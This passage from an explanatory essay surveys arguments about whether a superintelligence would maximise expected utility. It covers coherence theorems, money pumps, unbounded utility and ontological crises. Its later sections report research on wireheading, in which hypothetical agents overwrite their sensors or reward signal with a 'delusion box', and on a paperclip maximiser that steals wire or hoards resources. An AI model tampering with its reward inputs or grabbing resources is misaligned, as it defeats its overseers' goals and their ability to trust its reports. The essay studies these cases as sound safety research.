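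Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6, which is $1 more than at first, and cannot go to the morning classes. The program might have an unusual preference about prices that these choices satisfy. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and to save money, and it weighs these two aims differently from one decision to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to make its weights consistent. Its makers have a similar reason to fix it, and competitors that waste less may replace it.

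Such repairs would probably change the agent's preferences only slightly. If an agent treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, Grace expects it to settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or caring only about performing a particular sequence of twitches. A consistent agent also avoids undoing its own work, unlike a company whose three chief executives take turns in charge and reverse each other's policies. Grace therefore guesses that pressure towards coherence is usually also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

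Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, though well-designed machines might change faster. The pressure also doesn't affect a creature that tends to behave in certain ways but has nothing inside it resembling a preference, because it has no internal conflict to resolve.

This suggests reading the coherence theorems more modestly, as describing how an agent should pursue any goals it already has. Shah points out that *The Basic AI Drives* defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Yudkowsky's hospital example likewise assumes that the administrator wants to save lives. On this reading, the twitching robot is not a counterexample, because the theorems only cover agents that have goals. But then the theorems don't show that intelligence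 alone leads an agent to maximise expected utility, and we need another argument to show that a superintelligence will have goals about the world.

Shah thinks there are plausible arguments of that kind. One is that if developers reward a system for results, such as completed tasks, training will tend to weaken any habit of going round in circles, because doing so uses time and resources without increasing the reward. This is a good reason to expect some coherence in capable systems. It applies most directly to situations like those in training and to the resources that affected the score.

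### Agents that cannot compare everything

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the claim that a superintelligence must look like an expected utility maximiser. Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, though people in AI safety often believe that coherence theorems show this.

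Thornley reviews the theorems that people usually cite. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Leonard Savage's later theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

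Thornley doubts the completeness axiom, which says that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. An agent that has to choose will choose something, but it can lack a preference in two ways, and adding a small bonus to one option can show which. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

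Let A be the egg, A+ the egg and a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because B would need the same utility as both A and A+, but A+ must have a higher utility than A.

This agent appears open to exploitation. It starts with A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it might accept. The trader then offers A for B, and again it might accept. If it does, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, when it could have kept both. If it decides each time by tossing a fair coin, it has a one-in-four chance of this outcome.

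However, its preferences never force it to make both trades, whereas circular preferences do if the agent acts on them at each step. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+, it must refuse A, so it keeps the album. It then ends up with either A+ or B, neither of which is worse than what it had at the start. Refusing A violates none of its preferences, because it does not prefer A to B.

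Thornley shows that the rule protects such agents from every money pump designed to exploit gaps in their preferences. The proof assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know which trades are coming, and that they can predict their own later choices. An agent that looks ahead gives up an option only if something no worse will still be available, so the rule never leaves it without an acceptable choice. An agent that doesn't know which trades are coming may still lose, but the loss would be due to its ignorance.

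A critic might say it is unreasonable for the rule to require the agent to remember what it has given up. Once the agent has the album, the old offer is gone, and an agent that cares only about the future has no obvious reason to consider it. But Thornley needs only the weaker claim that a capable machine could follow the rule. The machine would have good reasons to do so, since the rule prevents losses and has no downside.

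Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent has a price it would pay to switch between any two worlds, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah agreed that completeness is an extra assumption, which his theorem makes by giving the agent a price for every switch. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had merely left an assumption unstated.

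Shah's construction still applies to Thornley's agent. A function over histories can give a high score to refusing the egg after giving up the egg and the dollar, and a different score to accepting the egg in other circumstances. So an observer can describe the agent as a maximiser, but only with a function that depends on what the agent has turned down, and not just on the egg, the dollar and the album.

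A paperclip maximiser is still possible. Any two numbers of paperclips can be compared, so an agent that ranks outcomes by that number has no gaps in its preferences. Thornley argues that a superintelligence could avoid sure losses without being anything like a paperclip maximiser.

### The price of being unexploitable

Even if every departure from the axioms allowed a sure loss, a superintelligence might not bother to remove them all. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examines this step. He suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness works when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he finds a gap in the argument for another axiom, continuity.

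An agent violates continuity if, for example, it would never accept any risk, however small, of a particular disaster in return for something slightly better than what it has. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, a 0.1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent gets something it wants for each penny, so it does not suffer a sure loss, though its choices may look foolish. A machine that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave this way. Bales sees no reason to assume that advanced AI would behave differently.

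Bales then weighs the benefits of being unexploitable against the costs. An agent loses money to a money pump only if somebody knows about its preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. In practice, exploiters mostly use threats, false information or better knowledge of the stock market, which work just as well against an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. A developer who wants an AI to keep its money might therefore do better to teach it finance than to make its preferences coherent.

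Coherence also requires computation, even for a machine that only approximates it. And an agent may not want its successors to be coherent. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a replacement with consistent preferences. The replacement must lack at least one of these preferences, so it might rank A above C and pay to swap C for A. The original machine prefers C to A, so it would think the replacement was paying to make things worse.

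Institutions offer some evidence that success does not require coherence. Company boards face fierce competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every member is consistent. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y from best to worst, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Presumably either the risk of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it. Bales acknowledges that this is only an analogy. A superintelligence could presumably repair its preferences more easily than a company could replace its voting system.

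The taxi example shows that circular preferences can leave an agent worse off even when no one exploits it. Bales accepts this, but thinks it supports only a limited immunity, against the sequences of choices that are likely to arise naturally. This leaves the weaker claim that advanced AI will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than it otherwise would, especially in situations it often meets and where exploitation is a serious danger. Because people may be among the likely exploiters, it might behave like a maximiser in most of its dealings with them but not elsewhere.

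### Preferences about actions

A fully coherent agent that no trader can exploit might still not resemble the paperclip maximiser, because a utility function can assign value to the agent's actions as well as to their results.

Suppose a machine M cares only about the number of paperclips. A second machine gets a utility of 1 for doing what M would do in its place if that is legal, or for doing nothing if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. If each machine can buy enough wire to make 500 paperclips or steal enough to make 800, M steals the wire and the second machine does nothing. If they can only buy wire, both do so and make 500 paperclips each. The second machine is as coherent as M, and makes just as many paperclips whenever M's best plan is legal.

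A utility function can also cover only a small part of the world. A chess engine evaluates only legal moves on the board, not insulting its opponent or breaking into the tournament's computers, although these might help it win. It still plays far better than any human. An agent can therefore be very good at something within fixed limits without caring about anything outside them.

These examples show that coherent agents with built-in restraint are possible. How likely they are depends on what developers can train and what they want to use. It is often easier to score an agent's results than its conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could first train an unrestricted agent, then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This would take roughly two training runs instead of one,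 and the unrestricted agent might itself be dangerous if it were very capable. But most companies do not want a machine that commits crimes on their behalf, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for restraint.

Training that rewards only results may also remove any preference about actions that gets in the way of those results. This is perhaps the best reason to expect capable systems to care mainly about outcomes, but it is a claim about training methods and does not depend on the coherence theorems.

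### Coherent preferences need not be simple

Even if these arguments succeeded completely, none of them would show that a superintelligence has an objective with a short description. Three outcomes can be strictly ranked in six ways and ten outcomes in 3,628,800, and all of these rankings are coherent. Ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips is one of them, and it satisfies the axioms no better than the others. As the number of outcomes grows, most rankings have no description much shorter than the full list.

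Becoming coherent also does not require an agent to give up any of its values. Suppose a machine cares about paperclips, staples and honesty, and trades them off inconsistently. By Grace's reasoning, it would settle on fixed rates of exchange, as with the red and blue balls, and then care about all three consistently. To become a paperclip maximiser, it would have to stop caring about staples and honesty, which it does not need to do to avoid money pumps.

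There may be other reasons to expect simplicity. Bales mentions that simple utility functions are easier to compute with, and that successful agents may have a general bias towards simplicity. Shah thinks a utility function would have to be relatively simple for a machine to represent it explicitly. But "relatively simple" covers a wide range. A neural network that used a billion numbers to judge outcomes would be far simpler than a list of every possible history of the universe, but far more complex than "as many paperclips as possible".

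## Objectives with no upper limit

The obvious utility function for a paperclip maximiser is the number of paperclips, U = n. This function is unbounded, because enough paperclips will exceed any given level of utility. That causes no trouble when an agent chooses between lotteries with finitely many prizes. But if an agent considers infinitely many possibilities, its expected utilities may be infinite or undefined, which leaves it with nothing to maximise. So there is some doubt about whether an ideal reasoner could have this objective. The usual fix is fairly simple, but it changes the agent's objective.

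### The St Petersburg gamble

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St Petersburg paradox in 1713. In a version for paperclips, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the machine wins 2^k paperclips if this takes k flips. The probability of needing exactly k flips is 2^(−k), so the expected number of paperclips is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

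This sum grows without limit. Every prize is finite, and the machine has only a one-in-four chance of winning more than four paperclips. But if U = n, it would give up any finite number of paperclips to play.

Making each extra paperclip worth less than the last does not solve the problem. If utility is the square root of the number of paperclips, this gamble has an expected utility of only about 2.41, the same as roughly six paperclips for certain. But the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes restore the paradox. If the machine wins 4^k paperclips instead, the square root of the prize is 2^k, and the expected utility is infinite again.

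The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that this gamble poses a problem even if the agent gives the offer only some chance of being genuine. A one-in-a-trillion chance of something with infinite expected utility also has infinite expected utility. If every available action leaves the machine some chance of playing, all its actions have the same infinite expected utility. This answers the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that anyone who offers the gamble is lying, because no bank has unlimited funds. The same answer applies to the objection that the matter available for making paperclips may be limited.

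### Long shots with finite prizes

Unbounded utility also produces strange choices when every sum is finite. Suppose the machine can have 500 paperclips for certain, or a one-in-10^12 chance of 10^15 paperclips and otherwise none. The expected number from the gamble is 10^(−12) × 10^15 = 1,000, so a machine with U = n gambles, and almost certainly ends up with nothing. If the odds were a thousand times worse, a prize a thousand times larger would make up for it. Someone who could convince the machine that there was even a tiny chance of a large enough prize could therefore persuade it to hand over almost anything.

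The machine makes no mistake by its own standards, because it values every paperclip equally. The example is relevant to whether anyone should want to build such a machine, but it does not show that one is impossible.

One could instead tell the machine to ignore very small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in 1777, because a healthy man of 56 disregards his roughly equal chance of dying within a day. But each possible order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a machine with this threshold would ignore every possible result of the shuffle. A threshold that varied from one decision to the next could avoid this, but the designer would need a rule for setting it.

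### De Blanc's theorem

The coin game might seem too artificial to worry about. De Blanc proved that an agent with sufficiently broad beliefs has the same trouble without anyone offering it a gamble. The theorem has five conditions:

- The agent and its environment take turns. The environment is a function that returns a perception for each sequence of actions.
- The agent gives every computable function of this kind a probability above zero.
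- Some computable function, given a program for any of these environments, returns a positive number no greater than the environment's probability. The probabilities therefore cannot shrink too quickly from one program to the next.
- The utility function takes the complete, infinite sequence of perceptions and returns a real number.
- Some program can calculate, from the first part of certain sequences, a minimum for the utility of the whole sequence. These minimums have no upper limit, even among sequences that match everything the agent has perceived so far.

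Any computable utility function with no upper limit on those sequences satisfies the last condition. For example, a machine's utility could be the stock figure it will read from a sensor on a certain future date, if that figure can be any whole number.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility instead has no lower limit in the same sense, expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If it has neither limit, as when the sensor reports paperclips made minus paperclips destroyed, expected utility is always undefined.

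The proof relies on short programs being able to produce enormous numbers. A program of a few hundred bits can print 10^(10^10), a one followed by ten billion zeros. AIXI gives a 300-bit hypothesis a weight of about 10^(−90). If that hypothesis predicts 10^(10^10) paperclips, multiplying by its weight removes only about 90 of the ten billion zeros.

To make this general, de Blanc lists all programs in order and takes the largest number that any of the first j produces, ignoring those that never finish. As j increases, this maximum infinitely often exceeds any limit that a computer could calculate from j, but the probabilities have a lower limit that a computer can calculate. So probability times utility is at least 1 for infinitely many hypotheses, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

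Comparing two policies by the difference in their expected utilities doesn't avoid de Blanc's problem. His hypotheses produce the same perceptions whatever the agent does, so they might cancel out in the comparison. But the agent also has to consider worlds that give a vast reward only if it next presses the left button, and others that do so only if it presses the right one. With these worlds included, the same construction makes the difference fail to converge.

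De Blanc (2007) gave an earlier proof in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, for a simpler setting where the agent chooses a number as the input to an unknown function and cares about the output. In this setting, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate, since some of these are unbounded but still have finite expectations. Its utility could also depend on something other than its perceptions, so the theorem does not cover a machine that values real paperclips instead of sensor readings. Such a machine may still have the same problem, because short programs can also describe worlds that contain enormous numbers of paperclips, and de Blanc thought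 the argument might extend to other kinds of utility function. De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to use a bounded utility function.

A real computer can examine only finitely many hypotheses, so its sums are always finite, but they may depend mainly on where it stops. A machine that considers at most 40 flips of the St Petersburg coin values the game at 40 paperclips, and one that considers 80 flips values it at 80. More computing power does not bring the machine closer to a correct answer, because the full sum has no finite value.

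### Savage's axioms and the case for a bound

Some decision theorists argue that rational agents have bounded utility functions. Their main support is the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) states the theorem as showing that an agent whose preferences satisfy seven axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of a bounded utility function.

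Savage did not foresee the bound, which he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn discovered later, according to Wakker (1993) in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. The bound again follows from the St Petersburg gamble. In Savage's system every assignment of consequences to states counts as an act, and there are events of every probability. If utility had no upper limit, the acts would therefore include a St Petersburg gamble and a second gamble that pays more if the first flip lands heads and is otherwise identical. The axioms require the agent to prefer the second gamble. But they also require indifference between any two acts that are both better than every act with bounded prizes, as these two gambles are. No agent can satisfy both requirements, so utility must be bounded.

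The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require utility to be bounded, because of the continuity axiom. Its argument shows only that no single outcome can have infinite utility. Every number of paperclips is finite, so U = n, where n is the number of paperclips, satisfies all four axioms as long as every lottery has finitely many prizes. The bound follows only if the agent must also rank lotteries with infinitely many prizes.

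Another response to the theorem is to change Savage's axioms. Wakker argues that their main fault is the completeness requirement, which forces the agent to compare all acts, including those with infinite or undefined expected utility. He relaxes this axiom, keeps the others, and obtains a version of the theorem that allows unbounded utility. *Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes new axioms that allow unbounded utilities but leave out the worst-behaved infinite gambles. Everything that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies these. The essay concludes that Savage's theorem is no reason to believe that utility is bounded, and that choosing the original axioms because they imply a bound would be circular.

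A commenter on the essay compared excluding these gambles to escaping an impossibility theorem about voting by excluding the elections that cause trouble. People give some credence to strange offers and have preferences about them. The essay's author replied that Savage's axioms rule out even more. The reply seems right as a defence of the mathematics, and it means the axioms cannot settle whether utility is bounded. But a superintelligence could presumably think of the excluded gambles, and it would need a way to respond if it thought one might be real.

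### A bounded paperclip maximiser

A designer who wants to avoid these problems can use a function such as U = n/(n + 1000). More paperclips are still always better, but utility never reaches 1. The objective is almost as short as before.

With this function, 500 paperclips for certain have a utility of 500/1,500, or about 0.333. The prize of 10^15 paperclips has a utility just below 1, so a one-in-10^12 chance of it is worth just under 10^(−12). The machine therefore takes the 500, and would prefer even one paperclip for certain, which is worth about 0.001. A larger prize would not change this choice, because the gamble can never be worth more than 10^(−12). The St Petersburg gamble is worth about 0.0095, so the machine would exchange it for ten paperclips.

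The machine's choice depends on the constant 1,000. If it were 10^18, both options would lie far below the level at which utility flattens out, and the machine would choose the gamble again. A bound limits how far a huge prize can make up for a tiny probability, but the designer still has to choose the scale. The bound also has a drawback. With the original constant, a million paperclips for certain have a utility of 0.9990, so the machine would choose them over a 99.8% chance of any larger number.

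*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also implies a bound on utility, but for a different reason. Its version of AIXI has finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, and its utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make almost no difference to utility. Every continuous function on the infinite histories of such an agent is bounded. Requiring continuity therefore guarantees that a best policy exists, but it also rules out a utility function with no upper limit.

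A machine with a bounded utility function may still use all the resources it has. After it has made a billion paperclips, its utility is 0.999999, and another billion would add only about 0.0000005. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the small number doesn't make the gain unimportant. If the machine's utility depends on nothing else, even the smallest gain justifies using all its remaining resources.

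Such a machine can gain more expected utility by making sure it has paperclips than by making more of them. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its sensors are faulty and it has made no paperclips at all. Reducing that chance to one in a billion, by building better sensors and checking again, would raise its expected utility by about 0.000001, twice as much as making the second billion paperclips. Guarding the paperclips against theft might be worthwhile for the same reason. A strict cap, with a utility of 1 for a thousand or more paperclips and 0 for fewer, would remove any reason to want more than a thousand for their own sake. But the machine could still go on counting, guarding and making spares forever, because each precaution makes it slightly more likely that the total is at least a thousand. To make it stop, a designer would have to add something else, such as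 a penalty for using resources.

### Acts that are better in every state

Savage's axioms also allow an agent with bounded utility to be indifferent between two acts even when one gives a better result in every state of the world.

The cause is that Savage's probabilities need not add up over infinitely many events. If no two events in a finite set can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities, but this can fail when the set is infinite. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, uses the example of a lottery in which every positive whole number is equally likely. The even numbers have probability 1/2 and the multiples of seven 1/7, but each single number has probability zero, even though the probability that some number is drawn is 1.

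Suppose the lottery draws the number k. One act pays 1/k and another pays 1/(k + 1), as in an example by the economist Peter Wakker. The first pays more whatever k is. But it pays more than a thousandth only if k is below 1,000, and those 999 numbers together have probability zero. The same is true for a millionth or any other positive amount, so both acts have an expected value of zero.

The bounded paperclip maximiser can face the same problem. Suppose it must choose between an act that produces k paperclips and one that produces 2k. The utility of k paperclips is below 0.999 only if k is below 999,000, which has probability zero, and the same is true of every utility level below 1. Both acts therefore have an expected utility of exactly 1, and the machine is indifferent between them, although the second always produces twice as many paperclips. As k increases, the second act produces more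 extra paperclips, but the utility they add shrinks towards zero. Removing the bound would not help, because both acts would then have infinite expected utility.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that such an agent can be indifferent between two acts when one is certain to turn out worse, and so be willing to exchange the better act for the worse one. This cannot happen when the acts have finitely many possible outcomes. Stinchcombe thought the example involved "not very much dominance", since the probability that the better act is better by at least a given amount is zero, however small that amount. He proposed adding extra states to carry the missing probability. The two acts give the same result in those states, so the agent's indifference makes sense.

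In April 2026, Li and Jingni Yang went beyond particular examples in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Li, 2026). They proved that if there are countably many states, as with the whole numbers, and consequences form a continuous range, every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms is indifferent between some pair of acts where one dominates the other. The dominant act is never worse, and it is strictly better throughout an event with positive probability. For larger infinite sets of states, the proof needs an additional axiom of set theory. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, stresses that the result is conditional. Restricting the states, acts or consequences can block it, and so can adding an axiom that requires the agent to prefer the dominant act. Another remedy is countable additivity, which makes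 probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many events and so rules out the lottery over all whole numbers.

Requiring countable additivity gives up less than Li suggests. Li argues that it abandons Savage's aim of covering every conceivable act, because some sets of states then have no probability. But Wakker (1993) points out in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* that Savage seems to have included every set of states only to keep the presentation simple, and that his proofs also work for a suitable smaller collection.

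These results matter mainly to the argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility because they would otherwise make choices that are worse by their own standards. When there are infinitely many states, an agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still make such choices. A real machine has finite memory, so it can represent only finitely many states and outcomes. If it gives each state a positive probability, an act that is better in every state has a higher expected utility.

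Rounding could still cause similar ties in practice. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, n/(n + 1000) comes out as exactly 1 for both 10^20 and 10^21 paperclips, so a machine that used this formula would rank the two outcomes equally. An engineer could fix this by having the machine minimise 1000/(n + 1000) instead, since computers store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near 1.

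## Keeping an objective meaningful when the agent's picture of the world changes

Every formula for a paperclip maximiser's utility, from n to n/(n + 1000), takes the number of paperclips as given. To count them, the machine has to identify paperclips in its own model of the world. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. If a designer writes a utility function using one ontology and the agent later adopts another, the function may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

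Someone who assigns utilities to states by hand has to understand those states. Programmers understand an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one that an agent learned from experience. They could forbid the agent to change its ontology, but that would make it much less capable, and a superintelligence would presumably outgrow any model that people could write for it. De Blanc's example is an agent that starts with a classical model of physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may not include atoms, and it can no longer calculate its utility, even though the region is as warm as before.

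Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), compares an agent whose picture of the world changes to a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may go on helping the poor for other reasons, but she has to work out what they are. Some goals do not survive at all, as when an agent told to find someone's sister discovers that the person has no sister. Pärnpuu argues that "ontological crisis" covers several problems that need different solutions. In some cases the new model describes the same things in finer detail, as when physicists found particles inside atoms. In others the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as with pointing a finger, which is harmless in one culture and insulting in another.

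### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case is an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website that Yudkowsky founded, uses diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition, carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even if the agent has unlimited computing power, its designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, which the entry calls the problem of unknown substrate. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model, which it calls unknown representation.

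The entry illustrates the first difficulty with hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses all describe universes of classical atoms. Each atom is a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

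The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses describes a universe with nuclei, so it cannot decide, as a chemist would, that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on counting. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and nobody knows what behaviour would result.

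Adding quantum hypotheses does not help if the utility function still counts only atoms that are basic objects. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that the universe is quantum, and so contains no basic carbon atoms. One plan would make a billion tonnes of diamond if the universe is quantum and none otherwise. Another would make one tonne if the universe consists of classical atoms and none otherwise. If utility is measured in tonnes of diamond made from basic carbon atoms, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.000001. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, although it is almost certain that this plan will produce no diamond.

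Not knowing how the machine will represent the world causes trouble even when the physics is settled. A practical machine could not track every atom in an aeroplane, so it would think about wings when studying aerodynamics and about atoms when doing chemistry. It would also look for more efficient ways to store what it knows. Suppose it starts to store each gem as a single record of mass and crystal structure, instead of a list of atoms. The gems have not changed, but a program that counts type-6 objects now finds none. According to Arbital, such changes are likely to cause problems long before the machine discovers any new physics.

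A commenter on the entry objected that the whole difficulty comes from writing a definition directly into the agent's model, which nearly everyone already considers a dead end. An agent that learned what "diamond" means from its perceptions could use the same learning process to apply the word under a new theory. The commenter said Bostrom had independently made much the same reply. This objection is a good reason not to write the utility function by hand, but the learning process must then pick out diamonds themselves, not just whatever looks like diamond on camera. The commenter agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

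### Translating a utility function from one model to another

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a hand-written utility function over to a new model automatically. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with probabilities that depend on the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The method looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability distribution over the states t of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

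U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

Mathematicians write this as U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U.

The method chooses φ by how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions, using a second map from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same observations. A computer measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adjusts both maps to make the total as small as possible. The method doesn't use the names of the states, so the designers don't have to understand the new model.

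De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The second column of this table shows the best map the program found in ten runs from random starting points, and the last two columns show the resulting utilities for two goals.

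| New cell | Corresponding old cells | Goal: right end | Goal: second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Third | Second (0.503), third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| Fourth | Third (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | Fourth (1) | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over to the new model almost unchanged. The agent's sensors distinguish the right end from every other cell, so the map sends the new right end to the old one with near certainty.

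The goal of standing in the second cell is an illustration added here, not one de Blanc discussed, but the result can be calculated from his published matrix. The new third cell has a utility of 0.503 × 1 + 0.496 × 0 = 0.503. Nobody chose this number, yet it would affect what the agent does. If the agent adds up its utility over time, it would prefer two minutes in the third cell, for a total of 1.006, to one minute in the second. Whether that suits the designer depends on why the second cell mattered, which neither model records. The third cell should be worth 0 if the second mattered because it is next to the left end, but 1 if it mattered because it is away from both ends.

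De Blanc noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. The new third cell is recovered much less reliably. It comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, as the second cell with 0.360, and as the fourth with 0.355. The program also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so a cell's utility can depend on where the search stopped. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Within those limits, it shows that a precise objective can be carried over to a new ontology, though sometimes in a slightly different form.

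### Objectives defined over inputs

An agent's inputs stay the same when its theory of the world changes. A machine that maximises the number arriving on a certain wire can read that number whether it believes in atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. AIXI avoids ontological crises this way, and a superintelligence could do the same with a very short objective. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

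Like AIXI with its reward button, an agent that cares only about a signal has a reason to tamper with it. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied the idea by giving imaginary agents a "delusion box", a program that can replace whatever the agent would have observed with anything the agent likes. *Model-based Utility Functions* summarises their argument. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let 1 be the largest possible reward per step. If the agent uses the box, its expected reward is at least p. If it does not, it gets an average reward r in worlds that contain the box and at most 1 in the others, so it can expect at most:

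r × p + (1 − p)

With r = 0.9, the agent should use the box once p is above about 0.91. If the box exists, the agent can bring p as close to 1 as it likes by exploring its surroundings. Ring and Orseau argued that agents that seek a goal defined by observations would also use the box, as would agents rewarded for correctly predicting their next observation. An agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it, because the box provides no new information.

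Daniel Dewey argued more generally that if people give an agent a reward signal, it will rearrange its environment to get the reward, whether or not this achieves what they wanted. It can do this without being deluded about anything.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Bill Hibbard's reply, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, was to compute utility in two steps. The agent first uses its actions and observations to infer a model of its environment, and then calculates utility from the states in that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He judges from his mental picture of the kitchen that they are resting and reasonably happy, so he would gain nothing by deceiving himself about them. In symbols, if h is the agent's history, q is the model it has learned, and z is a possible sequence of hidden states, then:

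u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Suppose a machine's utility is the number of paperclips in a warehouse, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that the warehouse contains 500 and a 20% chance that the warehouse is empty. Its expected utility is then 400. Playing a video of full shelves to its own camera would not raise this number, because the utility function is defined over states of the world, not over what the camera shows.

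In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a variable in the environment is either on or off and takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. It can be right on three steps out of four and guess correctly half the time on the other, so its average score is (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent can also overwrite its sensor's reading. If it always did so, it would have to guess at every step and its average would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

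The agent in this example keeps its sensor accurate because it needs information. In a completely predictable environment, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box. Hibbard acknowledges this, and also that two examples are not a general proof.

Hibbard's approach also assumes a solution to the problem of unknown representation: a designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, without knowing how that model will represent things. Hibbard suggests that the designer supply a specification, such as a person's name, description and photographs, for an algorithm to match with some structure in the model. The specification might match nothing, or several things. If the agent revises its model, the algorithm has to find the match again. Hibbard expects that designers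 will know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. That seems reasonable for a machine that sees the world roughly as people do, but less so for one that has replaced most human concepts with better ones.

### Getting a model to report what it represents

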